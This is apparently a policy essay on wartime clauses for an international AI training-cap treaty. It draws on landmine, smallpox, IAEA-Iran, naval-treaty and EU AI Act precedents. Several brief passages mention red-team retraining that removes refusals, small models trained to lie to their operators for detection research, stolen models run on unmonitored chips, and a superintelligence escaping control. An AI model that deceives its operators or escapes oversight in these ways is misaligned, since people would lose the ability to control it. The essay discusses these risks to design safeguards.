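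According to a June 2021 fact sheet from Landmine Monitor, 88 parties first kept 1,177,703 mines under the exception, an average of more than 13,000 each. They had since destroyed 88% of these, leaving 143,160. The fact sheet also reports that 99 parties kept no mines at all, including 37 that had once had stockpiles. For many countries, the minimum number "absolutely necessary" seems to have been zero.

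Counts of the states that still keep mines differ slightly. The Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's *Status of implementation of the Convention by States Parties, Progress Report 2024-2025* (2025) lists 58, while ICBL-CMC counted 62 in the 2025 edition of its annual survey. The gap may come from different treatment of old or missing reports, since only 79 of the 163 parties that owed a report in 2025 had filed one. The survey's 2026 edition appeared on 24 November, but *2026 Landmine Monitor out now*, an announcement by the mine-clearance charity MAG, gives no new figure for retained mines.

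Bangladesh shows how loose the standard can be. The Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's *Bangladesh* page lists 12,050 retained mines in 2018. The 2021 fact sheet and the December 2025 progress report give the same number, and the progress report adds that Bangladesh reported using none in 2024. A state that uses no mines in a year can hardly need 12,050 for training. Nobody had the power to make Bangladesh destroy the surplus, though reporting may eventually have had some effect. The Bangladesh Armed Forces Division's *Reporting Formats for Article 7* (2026), dated 15 April, gives a total of 11,924, after the army destroyed 126 mines during 2025. The remaining stock would last about 95 years at that rate, but the army says that a board is disposing of more.

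The slack has done little harm because a few thousand mines are not much use in a war. Finland, the other party with more than 12,000 mines when ICBL-CMC counted, left the convention in January 2026 and could then use its training mines to defend itself. At one mine per metre, 12,000 would cover 12 kilometres of its roughly 1,340-kilometre border with Russia. Finland will have to make or buy new mines if it wants a serious minefield, so the retained stock gave it almost no head start.

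### Drafting an exception for safety testing and defensive research

Most safety testing would not need an exception under MIRI's draft. Testers mainly run existing models, which the draft allows on monitored chips. They sometimes retrain a model to find out the worst a determined user could get from it, for example by training it not to refuse dangerous requests. This counts as post-training, but usually takes much less computation than the 10^23 FLOP at which the ban on post-training begins.

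An exception would matter for heavier retraining and for researchers who want to build larger models to see when dangerous abilities appear. Even then, researchers should first have to show that a smaller model would not work. Cambodia told the other parties to the Ottawa treaty that the mines it keeps no longer meet the treaty's definition of an anti-personnel mine, presumably because someone has disarmed them, and it evidently still has a use for them. Researchers can do something similar by training a small model to display a particular bad behaviour, such as lying to its operators, and then testing whether their methods detect it.

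Under Article IV(4) of MIRI's draft, the treaty's technical body may authorise "carveouts" for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that its director-general considers safe. A carveout can permit supervised runs above 10^24 FLOP, and can also create a presumption that smaller monitored runs will be approved. In the web version, each carveout needs votes from at least ten of the council's fifteen members. In the November 2025 version, the technical body decides and any council member can veto its decisions, so the United States and China could each block the other's safety research during a war.

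The power is broader than anything in Ottawa's Article 3. The phrase "other activities" would allow a defence ministry to train a larger model for targeting if the director-general could be persuaded that it was safe. The article is also hard to reconcile with MIRI's view that nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. A director-general could honestly call a self-driving system safe in advance, but the most anyone could say about a general-purpose model ten times over the cap is that models of that size have been safe so far.

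A narrower exception, in the style of Ottawa and Schedule 1, might read:

1. The technical body may authorise a party to exceed a training cap in order to test the safety of AI models or to develop protection against harmful AI systems.
2. The computation shall not exceed the minimum absolutely necessary for the stated test. A party's authorised runs shall not exceed 10^25 FLOP in total in any year.
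3. The party shall carry out the run and the tests at one declared facility of no more than 1,000 H100-equivalents, with no connection to outside networks.
4. The party and the technical body shall control access to the model jointly, and neither shall remove a copy.
5. The party shall report the planned and actual use of the model, and shall delete every copy within 90 days of the end of the run, with inspectors present.
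6. No party shall use the model for any other purpose, in peace or in war.

The figures are only illustrations, but there are reasons for them. A run of 10^25 FLOP is ten times MIRI's cap but far smaller than the largest runs of 2025, so the exception would only allow training at scales that developers have already explored. Experience at those scales will become less reassuring as training methods improve, and the parties would have to lower the number. The limit would also exclude the models that safety researchers most want to study, which are larger than any that exist.

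The limit of 1,000 H100-equivalents serves the same purpose as the 100-litre limit on vessels. Running at full speed, a site of that size would need about 117 days to use up the yearly allowance and more than three years to reach 10^26 FLOP. A party that misused its safety laboratory in a war would therefore be slow to build a frontier model there. It could use its other clusters instead, but it could do that without the exception too.

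Paragraph 1 uses the phrase "protection against harmful AI systems" because "defensive research" would be too broad. Ministries of defence can call nearly everything they do defensive. The chemical convention avoids this problem by tying protective purposes directly to toxic chemicals and chemical weapons, and the AI wording does the same for harmful AI. An army could use the exception to learn how to stop an AI-driven cyberattack, but not to plan an offensive. This is far narrower than a clause that excluded all military activity from the treaty.

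The technical body could also authorise a run in stages. MIRI's draft lets it demand copies of a partly trained model, called checkpoints, and order a pause if it sees worrying abilities. If the body tested the model each time the computation doubled from 10^24 FLOP, it would have three chances to stop the run before 10^25. Staged testing guards against accidents better than any statement of purpose, provided the tests reveal what the model can do.

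### Copies, and what can be limited instead

Ottawa's rule limits the number of mines a state may keep, but a numerical limit is of little use for models. "The minimum number absolutely necessary" is always one copy, and a state can make any number more from it. A model with 100 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 200 gigabytes. It fits on a portable drive and would take less than three minutes to copy over a connection of 10 gigabits a second.

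Models are not used up either. When an instructor blows up a training mine, the stock shrinks, so an outsider can compare what a state holds with what it uses. That comparison made Bangladesh's 12,050 mines look excessive. A laboratory can test the same model ten thousand times and still have it, so no pattern of use would show that the laboratory had finished with it.

Finland cannot do much with 12,000 mines, but a single model could be very useful to an army. An army that already runs a similar model on its networks might be able to swap in the new one within hours, though fitting a model into weapons that have never used one would take much longer.

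Chip monitoring would not reliably detect a stolen copy. By MIRI's figures, a cluster of 16 H100 chips has 1,280 gigabytes of memory, enough to store the parameters of six copies of that 100-billion-parameter model. A cluster of this size does not have to be declared. The declaration threshold makes large training runs impractically slow on undeclared chips, but running a finished model takes much less hardware than training one. A treaty that authorises a dangerous model therefore creates the risk that someone will steal it and run it on unmonitored chips.

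MIRI's monitoring could create extra copies of dangerous models. Under Article IV, a party must send checkpoints, including the final model, to the treaty's staff on request. This is sensible for ordinary runs below the cap, but for an authorised dangerous model it would put a second copy in another building with different guards. Article XIII has a better arrangement, which lets the treaty's officials test models at the monitored cluster where the models are already held. The sample clause requires this by forbidding either side to remove a copy.

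Smallpox is a closer precedent than mines, since a virus can also be copied and laboratory work does not use it up. After smallpox was eradicated, the World Health Organization (WHO) persuaded laboratories to destroy their samples or hand them over. Since the 1980s only two sites have had permission to keep the virus, one in the United States and one in Russia. WHO teams inspect both, and a WHO committee reviews the research proposals. The arrangement controls where the virus is kept and who holds it, without trying to set a minimum number of virus particles.

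The arrangement for retaining smallpox stocks has held up fairly well, but it offers some warnings for a treaty drafter. In 2014, workers clearing a storeroom at the US National Institutes of Health found forgotten vials of smallpox that no inspector had known about. A few years later, Canadian scientists built horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from pieces of DNA ordered by mail, so guarding the samples is no longer enough if the instructions for making the virus are public. For AI, the equivalent instructions are the training method, which people could memorize and take out of a safety laboratory. Time limits can also slip. In 1996 the World Health Assembly recommended destroying the last smallpox stocks in June 1999, but it has repeatedly postponed the date because some governments wanted more research.

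| Limit on | Existing example | What it would do for an AI model or run | What a war would do to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | Ottawa's minimum number of mines | Very little, as one copy can produce more | Very little, for the same reason |
| Size | One tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals; 100-litre vessels | Restrains what the model can do and how fast the site could build a larger one | Leaves finished models no larger than before; a party needs chips and time to exceed it |
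| Place | The single small-scale facility | Gives inspectors one site and one set of cables to check | Makes the site a target and gives the party a reason to move the model |
| Custody | WHO oversight of smallpox | Prevents use without outside consent, mainly while the model is switched off | Fails if the host seizes the site |
| Time | The planned destruction of smallpox | Shortens the period in which a war could start while the model exists | Invites the party to keep the model until the war is over |

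Custody might be the best of these options in peacetime. The party could encrypt the model and split the key with the technical body, so that neither could start it alone. But a split key protects the model well only when it is off, because the chips have to work on the unencrypted parameters while it is running, and a host that controls the building can bring in its own engineers.

Suppose that State A is thirty days into an authorised test when State B invades. A's safety laboratory holds the most capable model in the country, and the inspectors are leaving. The clause still forbids A to use the model for the war, and A cannot plead that the war created an exception. If the inspectors watch the laboratory delete the model before they go, they cannot prove that nobody copied it earlier. If they leave it encrypted, A has months to try to break the encryption.

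In either case A may end up with the model, and by then only the limit on its size still constrains A. A cannot turn a model trained with 10^25 FLOP into one of 10^26 without a great deal more training, which other states have some chance of noticing. A drafter should therefore set the ceiling for authorised runs assuming that an army at war will one day have every model built under the exception. If the parties could not accept an army at war having a model of a given size, they should not authorise one of that size, even for safety testing.

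## Choosing between process and outcome obligations

An outcome obligation requires or forbids a particular result. A ceiling on authorised training runs is one example, and a party breaches it if a single run exceeds the ceiling, whatever precautions the party took. A process obligation requires a party to take a particular step, such as filing a register of chips, testing a model or admitting inspectors. A party that takes the step has complied, even if someone on its territory later builds a dangerous AI system.

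Treaties usually reserve absolute wording for outcomes. The Ottawa Convention applies "never under any circumstances" to its ban on mines but not to its duty to report every year. An AI treaty would depend much more on process obligations than the Ottawa Convention does, because outsiders cannot see a training run the way they can see a minefield.

### Conduct and result

International lawyers have older terms for outcome and process obligations. An obligation of result requires a state to achieve something, while an obligation of conduct requires it to make a proper effort. The distinction comes from French contract law, where a haulier must deliver the customer's parcel, but a doctor must only treat the patient competently, not cure them.

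Process and outcome obligations correspond only loosely to obligations of conduct and result. A duty to file a register every 90 days is a process obligation, yet a party that misses the date cannot excuse itself by saying it tried hard. A treaty can also name an outcome and require only that parties try to achieve it.

| | The party must succeed | The party must make a proper effort |
|---|---|---|
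| Process | File the chip register every 90 days | Supervise data centres competently |
| Outcome | Carry out no training run above the cap | Use all available means to stop private developers from exceeding the cap |

A breach of a process obligation can be easy to prove but have little consequence for the state that commits it. In *Pulp Mills* (2010), the International Court of Justice applied both process and outcome obligations. Uruguay had authorised two pulp mills on the river it shares with Argentina without first informing the joint river commission, which a treaty between the two states required. The Court found that Uruguay had broken this process obligation, but not that it had failed to protect the river from pollution. Argentina's only remedy for the missing notice was the Court's declaration that Uruguay had been wrong, and the mill that had opened kept running.

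### Due diligence in a war

Courts judge effort by a standard called due diligence. In the *Bosnian Genocide* case (2007), which concerned the Srebrenica massacre of 1995, the International Court of Justice held that a state need not succeed in preventing genocide but must "employ all means reasonably available" to it. Serbia breached this duty because it had considerable influence over the Bosnian Serb forces and did not use it to try to prevent the massacre. It could not have avoided responsibility by proving that its efforts would have failed.

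The Court has since applied the standard to the environment. In *Pulp Mills*, it added that a state must both adopt rules and enforce them with some vigilance. In its 2025 opinion on climate change, it said that the measures required of a state depend on its capabilities and on what is reasonable in its specific circumstances. But it called the standard for protecting the climate "stringent" because the risk is serious. Foster (2025), in *The 2025 International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States*, describes this standard as a duty on states to do their utmost.

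War would lower what this standard requires in some ways and raise it in others. Suppose an AI treaty required each party to use all reasonably available means to stop private developers from exceeding the training cap. If a party's supervisors had joined the army and its capital had power for half the day, a tribunal would expect less of it than in peacetime. But war also gives developers and generals more reason to attempt a large run, and on the Court's reasoning a graver risk calls for more vigilance. Since the standard already takes the war into account, such a duty could apply in all circumstances without demanding the impossible.

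The flexibility makes the duty harder to enforce. Forlati points out in *The Legal Obligation to Prevent Genocide* that the Court held states responsible only for manifest breaches, so a government that had made some effort would be difficult to condemn. The Court also said that a state breaches the duty to prevent genocide only if genocide occurs. A duty to prevent superintelligence would be worthless if nobody could break it until a superintelligence existed. The drafter should therefore say that a party violates the duty by failing to supervise, even if nobody exceeds the cap.

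Due diligence is also the wrong standard for what a state does itself, because a defence ministry can decide not to start a training run. A single sentence in MIRI's Article IV forbids a party to "carry out" or "permit" an oversized run, and a drafter should separate the two. An absolute ban suits runs by the state and its contractors, while due diligence suits runs by everyone else, including people in territory that the state has lost to an invader.

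### Four questions for each duty

How well a duty would survive a war depends on whether a party can perform it under attack, whether doing so would reveal secrets to the enemy, whether others can see a breach, and whether anyone can undo the harm it causes.

| Duty | Performable under attack? | Reveals secrets? | Breach visible? | Harm reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry out no run above the cap (outcome) | Yes | No, but checking it may | Only with access or good records | Hardly, since the model can be copied |
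| Keep no undeclared large cluster (outcome) | Yes | No, but checking it may | Often, even after the war | Mostly, by removing the chips |
| File and update a chip register (process) | Usually | Yes, locations and damage | A missing report is obvious, a false one is not | A late report can fill the gap, but the enemy keeps what it learned |
| Admit inspectors (process) | Often not | Yes | At once | Partly |
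| Review a model before military use (process) | Yes | Very little | No | Sometimes, by withdrawing the model |
| Keep humans involved in military decisions (process) | Mostly | No | Rarely | Not for the people killed |

The outcome obligations do best on the first question because they only require a party to refrain from something. A government can refrain from training a model even while it is being bombed. Process obligations require people to do things, and in a war those people may be dead, conscripted or out of contact.

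### Nuclear inspections in Iran since June 2025

The best recent evidence on inspections in wartime comes from Iran. Its safeguards agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, has been in force since 1974. It requires Iran to account for its nuclear material, describe its facilities and admit inspectors, and it has no wartime clause.

Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined on 22 June. The IAEA stopped inspecting when the attacks began, and its *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) records that Iran agreed to this. By the end of the month, the agency had withdrawn all its inspectors for their safety. On 2 July, Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. According to RUSI's *Implications of Strikes on Iran’s Nuclear Sites for IAEA Credibility*,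 the law's conditions for resuming cooperation included assurances about the safety of Iran's facilities and scientists, and recognition of a right to enrich uranium.

The two sides then argued about what the agreement required in a war. Rafael Grossi, the agency's head, told Iran in August that it could not suspend the agreement "under any circumstances", a phrase that does not appear in the agreement. An Iranian spokesman replied that the agreement was meant for "normal conditions, not wartime situations", as quoted in Iran Daily's *IAEA Safeguards Agreement fails to address post-war conditions*. Iran's nuclear chief told the agency's members that Iran was still a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and wanted new arrangements, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

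Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed on new inspection procedures in Cairo on 9 September 2025, and Iran let inspectors back into some undamaged facilities. On 20 November the agency's board voted 19 to 3, with 12 abstentions, that Iran must comply "fully and without qualification", according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. Iran cancelled the Cairo agreement the same day. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, and the agency again stopped work.

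Inspectors have still not returned to the bombed sites. They cannot account for 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, which Grossi has said could be enough for ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. The agency aims to check such material every month and has now missed about 17 checks. In November 2026, Iran told the agency that talks on monitoring could not proceed while President Trump was threatening more attacks (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*, 2026). On 19 November, four Western governments told the agency's board that no technical obstacle prevented inspections (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). Iran's ambassador said that holding Iran responsible reversed cause and effect (Press TV, *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*, 2026).

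Iran's legal excuse seems weak for much of this period. Under the 2001 articles on state responsibility, force majeure excuses a state only if an outside event makes performance materially impossible. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) quotes a letter in which Iran calls normal inspections "legally untenable and materially impracticable", which is a lower standard than impossibility. Inspectors cannot enter a collapsed tunnel, but 13 of Iran's 22 declared facilities escaped the strikes of June 2025, and a year later the agency had access to only those at the Bushehr power station.

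Iran's concern about secrets is harder to dismiss, and a chip register raises the same problem. The agency says the agreement obliges Iran to report on the bombed facilities and the material inside them "without delay". That report would help an air force plan another raid, because it would show which targets had survived. Iran has also complained about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme. In May 2025, a month before the United States bombed the underground plant at Fordow, two inspectors took pages describing part of the plant's interior back to Vienna. The agency returned the pages, expressed regret and said they contained nothing that compromised the plant's security, but Iran still barred the two inspectors.

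Satellites have been only a partial substitute for inspectors. The agency saw regular traffic at the entrance to tunnels at Isfahan where Iran had stored enriched uranium, but it could not see what the vehicles were carrying. Satellites can likewise show activity outside a data centre, but not what is happening inside.

The inspections at Bushehr, a power station that runs on Russian fuel, are the most encouraging part of the record. Arms Control Association's *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?* says that Russia insisted on the visits of August and September 2025 to meet the terms of its nuclear cooperation agreement with Iran. Inspectors returned in June 2026, although attacks that spring had damaged a structure about 350 metres from the reactor. Iran seems to have kept admitting inspectors where a supplier it needed wanted them. States that supply AI chips could likewise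 make future deliveries depend on inspections, though this would have less effect on a party that makes its own chips or already has enough for the war.

The war's effect on inspections in Iran is hard to separate from the effect of Iran's earlier disputes with the agency. Iran had cut back the agency's access in 2021, and the agency's board found it in breach of its safeguards agreement on 12 June 2025, the day before the first attack. A government with a better record might have let the inspectors return sooner.

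### Annual reports on landmines

Filing a report is a much lighter duty than admitting inspectors, but under the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention, even states at peace sometimes fail to do it. Of the 163 parties that owed a report in 2025, 79 had filed one, including Ukraine, Sudan and Yemen, which were all at war. The Bahamas and Barbados, both at peace, last reported in 2009 and 2003 respectively, according to the convention's progress report.

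Whether a party still has mined land to clear is a better predictor of whether it reports. The progress report lists 34 such parties, and 26 of them (76%) had reported, compared with 53 of the other 129 (41%). The 34 include several countries with fighting on their territory, though the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Burkina Faso were among those that had not reported. Parties with mined land probably report more because they want foreign money for clearance and need the other parties to extend their deadlines. These reasons don't apply to a party like the Bahamas, which also has little to report.

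As with Bushehr, parties seem most likely to keep performing a process obligation when doing so gets them something they want. Their performance may still be weak evidence that they are complying with the outcome obligation. Ukraine filed its report in the same year it declared the convention suspended, amid growing evidence that its soldiers were using the banned mines.

### Legal reviews of new weapons

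Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, is a process obligation written for armed forces. A party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Before a navy buys a new torpedo, for example, its lawyers review the test results and may approve the weapon, reject it or restrict its use.

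Armies can accept this duty because the state reviews its own weapons, admits no foreigners and does not have to publish the result. The review can continue during a war, and the duty covers weapons an army buys in a hurry after fighting starts. But outsiders usually cannot tell whether a review took place, and researchers have identified only a small minority of the Protocol's parties that carry out reviews regularly. The United States never ratified the Protocol, although the Pentagon has required legal reviews of weapons since the 1970s.

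An AI treaty could require a similar review before armed forces adapt or deploy a general-purpose model. It would have to define what counts as new, because a model can change with every round of training, and new instructions can turn a supply planner into a target selector. It could require a fresh review after a set amount of post-training and whenever the model gets a new military task. It should not depend on the phrase "means or method of warfare", which might not cover a supply planner.

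Article 36 is much less useful for limiting training. It requires states to determine whether using a weapon would be lawful, whereas MIRI worries that building certain models is itself dangerous. If lawyers see a model only after training, their advice may come too late.

### The two-tier approach to autonomous weapons

Many governments want a treaty on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. The usual "two-tier" proposal would prohibit autonomous weapons that armies could not use lawfully, including those whose effects their users cannot sufficiently predict. Armies could use other autonomous weapons under rules on matters such as the kinds of target, the area and duration of an attack, testing, and a human's ability to intervene. The ICRC would also prohibit autonomous weapons designed to attack people.

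The approach suits a treaty that has to work in wartime. The prohibitions are outcome obligations and could take absolute wording. The regulations allow for military needs but still apply in war, because that is when armies would mostly use the weapons. An AI treaty could likewise prohibit building superintelligence under any circumstances and regulate how armies run and adapt ordinary models.

States will find it hard to agree on what to prohibit. If the treaty prohibits only weapons that existing law makes unusable, states can accept it without giving anything up, but it changes little. Governments will want anything with real military value to be regulated rather than prohibited. In an AI treaty, the training cap would face this pressure first.

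The two-tier approach has not yet produced a treaty. The review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where states have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years, ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate one. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), campaigners counted 98 states that supported or were open to a binding treaty, but the convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, and the United States and Russia were among those opposed. The conference gave a group of government experts until the end of 2028 to draft an instrument, but did not decide whether it will be binding. The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided, called this "a significant step forward". Ziegler (2026) was less positive in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*.

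The result is weak evidence against the two-tier structure itself. The United States wanted voluntary norms and Russia argued that existing law was enough, so both would probably have resisted a binding treaty of any design. The result is stronger evidence that an AI treaty would struggle if it needed the United States to accept binding limits on its armed forces.

### American and Chinese statements on human control

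The United States and China have come closer to agreement on how armies should use AI. After Presidents Trump and Xi discussed the subject in Shenzhen in November 2026, Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) noted that no written statement from the talks included this. In its account, China said that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as quoted in Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

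Bessent's version, taken as a rule, is a process obligation, and the word "always" leaves no exception for an army that is losing. The rule would restrict how each side's armed forces make decisions, but not which models either side trains or runs. Armies could usually follow it in combat, though a drone whose radio link the enemy had jammed would have to break off its attack or proceed without a human.

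A breach would be very hard to detect. Vaynman and Volpe's case for regulating behaviour depends on outsiders being able to observe its effects, but a bomb makes the same crater whether an officer or a program chose the target. The word "involved" could also describe an officer who approves a machine's suggestions every few seconds without reading them. China's phrase might require more, since a person can be involved in a decision without controlling it.

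In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their published accounts. So far these are political statements, and neither government could legally hold the other to them. A treaty could adopt a broader version of this rule, but it would need to define the decisions it covers and require armies to keep records of who approved them. Investigators could then examine the records after a war, if the armies had kept them honestly.

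### When inspections stop

Drafters can easily make an outcome ban absolute because a party can always refrain, but other states may trust the ban only while inspectors can check it, and war may drive the inspectors out. A cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents could exceed MIRI's cap several times over by the time a monthly inspection was overdue.

Making the inspection duty absolute as well would not be enough. IAEA Director General Rafael Grossi has treated Iran's duty as absolute since 2025 but has not got any inspectors into Fordow. The agency itself withdrew when the bombing began, and no duty on the host state can oblige foreign inspectors to work through an air raid.

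The gap in inspections does less damage when the restricted item is still there afterwards. Inspectors who return to Iran can look for the uranium and weigh it, and those who return to a data centre can count the chips. But a training run leaves the chips looking the same as before, and a party could delete its records and hide the model on a portable drive.

One remedy is for data centres to keep sealed logs during the war. Each week the party would send the treaty body a hash of the logs, a short string of characters calculated from their contents. Changing the logs would change the hash, so inspectors would notice if the party rewrote them later. An enemy could learn almost nothing from the hash, and the party would open the logs only after the fighting. This works only if the equipment recorded the truth, and Baker and colleagues do not yet expect technical methods to withstand a determined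 state. Inspectors would also discover a violation only after the war. That may still deter a government that wants to buy chips or keep allies afterwards, but it would not protect against a superintelligence that escapes control in the meantime.

The treaty should at least keep the ban on superintelligence in force if inspections fail. Under Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a serious enough breach by one party can entitle others to suspend a treaty. If State A shut out inspectors while State B was bombing it, B might claim that A's breach had released B from the training cap. The drafter can block that claim by writing that no party's failure to report or admit inspectors releases any other party from the ban or the cap.

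Such a sentence would settle the legal position, but B would still not know what A's chips were doing. If B came to believe that A was training a forbidden model, it would have to decide whether to keep obeying a cap that its enemy might be ignoring. B would still have a reason not to build superintelligence, because building it would endanger B itself. But B could lose a real military advantage by forgoing an ordinary training run slightly above the cap, and without inspectors it might never learn whether A had complied too.

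## Choosing another wartime clause where an absolute one does not fit

A government that cannot tell whether its enemy is obeying a training cap will want a lawful way to stop obeying it. Leaving the treaty may take too long, because war delays withdrawal from the Ottawa Convention and the "supreme interests" clause in MIRI's draft requires 12 months' notice. Treaties on ships, aircraft, trade and nuclear fuel give states other ways out of their obligations. They regulated things that armed forces also used and would not give up, and an AI treaty would be in roughly the same position.

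Several of these clauses apply in peacetime as well, so a drafter who copies one may give away much more than a wartime exception.

### Leaving military activity out of the treaty

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature in 2024. It requires parties to keep their use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Under Article 3(4), matters of national defence "do not fall within the scope of this Convention" (Council of Europe, 2024). Under Article 3(2), a party "shall not be required" to apply the convention to AI activities that protect its national security interests, provided it respects international law and its own democratic institutions. A government could therefore choose to apply the convention to its intelligence service, but its army would remain outside the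 convention's scope.

Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) calls the security clause a "blanket exemption". The Council of Europe's explanatory report (2024) reads the clause more narrowly, so that a dual-use system stays within the convention insofar as it is intended for purposes unrelated to national security. The report also explains that the sentence on defence comes from the Council's founding statute, which excludes defence from the Council's work. The sentence is therefore weak evidence of what governments think about military AI.

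The convention is not yet in force. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories in October 2026, including the United States, Britain, Israel and Japan, but only the European Union had ratified it. BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* reports that five signatories, including three members of the Council of Europe, must ratify the convention before it takes effect.

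When it signed in May 2025, Ukraine declared that the convention would not apply to territory under Russian occupation until Russia's aggression had ended and Ukraine had regained control of its border. An AI treaty could include a similar wartime clause for data centres that a party has lost to an invader. The exception would depend on who controls the building, which outsiders can usually establish.

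The EU's AI Act, which is already law, excludes AI systems that people sell or use "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes" (Article 2(3), reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*). A company that sells the same system to an army and to hospitals still has to comply. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 24*, the EU made the exclusion because it considered public international law the better place to regulate military AI. There is no international treaty on the subject yet.

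Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) reported that the Act's rules on AI models became enforceable on 2 August 2026. The duties for the high-risk uses listed in its Annex III, such as recruitment, apply from 2 December 2027, according to Modulos' *AI governance for defense across military, dual-use and civilian AI*. The exclusion also affects what officials may discuss. EU Monitor quotes a proposal that the European Commission should refrain from discussing national security uses of AI when it meets the other parties to the Council of Europe's convention.

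The United Nations drew a similar line in August 2025 when it created a scientific panel on AI and an annual conference called the Global Dialogue. The resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), limits both to "the non-military domain". Negotiators widened this limit during drafting. In the second revision of the draft, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), the phrase described only an earlier agreement, the Global Digital Compact. The third draft applied it to the resolution itself, and the fourth, in July, extended it to everything the panel and the conference do.

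Because of this limit, the panel's first assessment, the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), leaves out autonomous weapons and the misuse of chemical and biological technology where it concerns armed forces. The report therefore covers a terrorist who uses AI to design a pathogen, but not an army that does the same. The General Assembly may reconsider the mandate in the session that opens in September 2027.

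In a treaty on training, an exclusion like these would let a defence ministry carry out a training run of any size, in peace as well as war. The word "exclusively" would help only a little. A ministry could train a model for its soldiers and share it with civilian agencies a year later, and by the time the treaty applied, the model would already exist. Companies would also have a reason to look for a military sponsor. SecurityWeek remarks that in tense times a government can define almost anything as a matter of national security, and Verfassungsblog points out that national security is hard to separate from ordinary public security in practice.

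A drafter should also avoid copying Article 3(3) of the Council of Europe's convention, which exempts most research and development on systems that are not yet available for use. That exemption is reasonable in a treaty about how AI affects people's rights, but a training run develops a system that nobody can use yet, so the same wording would exempt nearly everything a training cap is meant to limit.

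### A softer standard for warships

The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea requires states to protect the marine environment. Article 236 exempts warships and other government vessels from those rules, but states must still take "appropriate measures" to see that their vessels act consistently with the convention "so far as is reasonable and practicable". The measures must not impair the vessels' operations. The state judges for itself what is practicable. The article covers a vessel only while the state uses it solely for non-commercial government service.

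MARPOL, the main treaty on pollution from ships, has almost the same wording, and the US Navy's handling of plastic waste shows what that wording can achieve. MARPOL has forbidden ships to dump plastic at sea since the end of 1988. It exempted warships, but Congress told the Navy to comply by the end of 1993. The Navy's crowded ships had no room to store months of plastic waste, so Congress moved the deadline to the end of 1998 for surface ships and 2008 for submarines. In the meantime, the Navy developed machines that melt plastic waste into discs. The Navy did change its practice, but its surface ships had ten years longer than merchant ships to comply, and its submarines had twenty. The change also required pressure from a national legislature, which many armed forces do not face.

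In an AI treaty, the wording of Article 236 suits duties to test models, secure them and keep records of their use. An army could test a new targeting model thoroughly in peacetime and more briefly during an offensive, and still be doing what was practicable. The same wording would defeat a cap on training compute. A ministry that wanted a run of 10^26 FLOP would say that obeying a cap of 10^24 would impair its operations, and Article 236 would then excuse it from the cap.

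The rule on government service is worth copying, however. Under it, a data centre that rents some of its chips to a ministry and the rest to banks would not qualify for the softer standard. To qualify, the ministry would have to move its work to separate chips, which would make it easier for inspectors to know which kind of site they were dealing with.

### Suspension on notice in the naval treaties

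The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited battleships and aircraft carriers, which its five parties would want in a war. Under Article XXII, a party at war could suspend its obligations "for the period of hostilities" if the war, in its own opinion, affected the naval defence of its national security. It first had to notify the others that the emergency required suspension. The others would then consult about changing the treaty as it applied among themselves. If they could not agree, each of them could also suspend its obligations, even if it was at peace.

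Two obligations stayed in force during a war. Article XIII forbade a party to turn a ship it had promised to scrap back into a warship. Article XVII forbade it to seize warships it was building for another party, as Britain had done with two Ottoman battleships in 1914. The drafters had picked out the acts that would do most to make the parties regret having trusted each other.

The London Naval Treaty of 1936 replaced the Washington treaty and loosened its wartime clause. Article 24 let a party at war suspend "any or all" of its obligations, with none exempt. The party had to name the obligations it was suspending and give prompt notice, though not advance notice. After the fighting stopped, the parties had to consult and fix a date for the suspended obligations to resume.

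Britain suspended the treaty when war broke out in September 1939, and it expired at the end of 1942, before the war ended. The suspension made almost no difference to battleships, because Britain started only one after the war began, HMS *Vanguard*, and finished it in 1946. The clause mattered more for several smaller types of warship, which took much less time to build.

Suspending a training cap would be far more dangerous. A party with 100,000 H100-equivalents could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about twelve days at full speed. If its notice of suspension took effect at once, the other parties could learn of the suspension and of the finished model in the same month. A waiting period would help, but a state under attack will resent having to wait, and its enemy will take the notice as a reason to start its own run.

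The clause also failed to keep Japan in the Washington treaty. In December 1934, while at peace with the other parties, Japan gave notice that it would leave in two years. It objected to having a smaller quota than Britain and the United States, which no wartime exception could fix. An AI treaty that locked in one country's lead over another would have the same problem.

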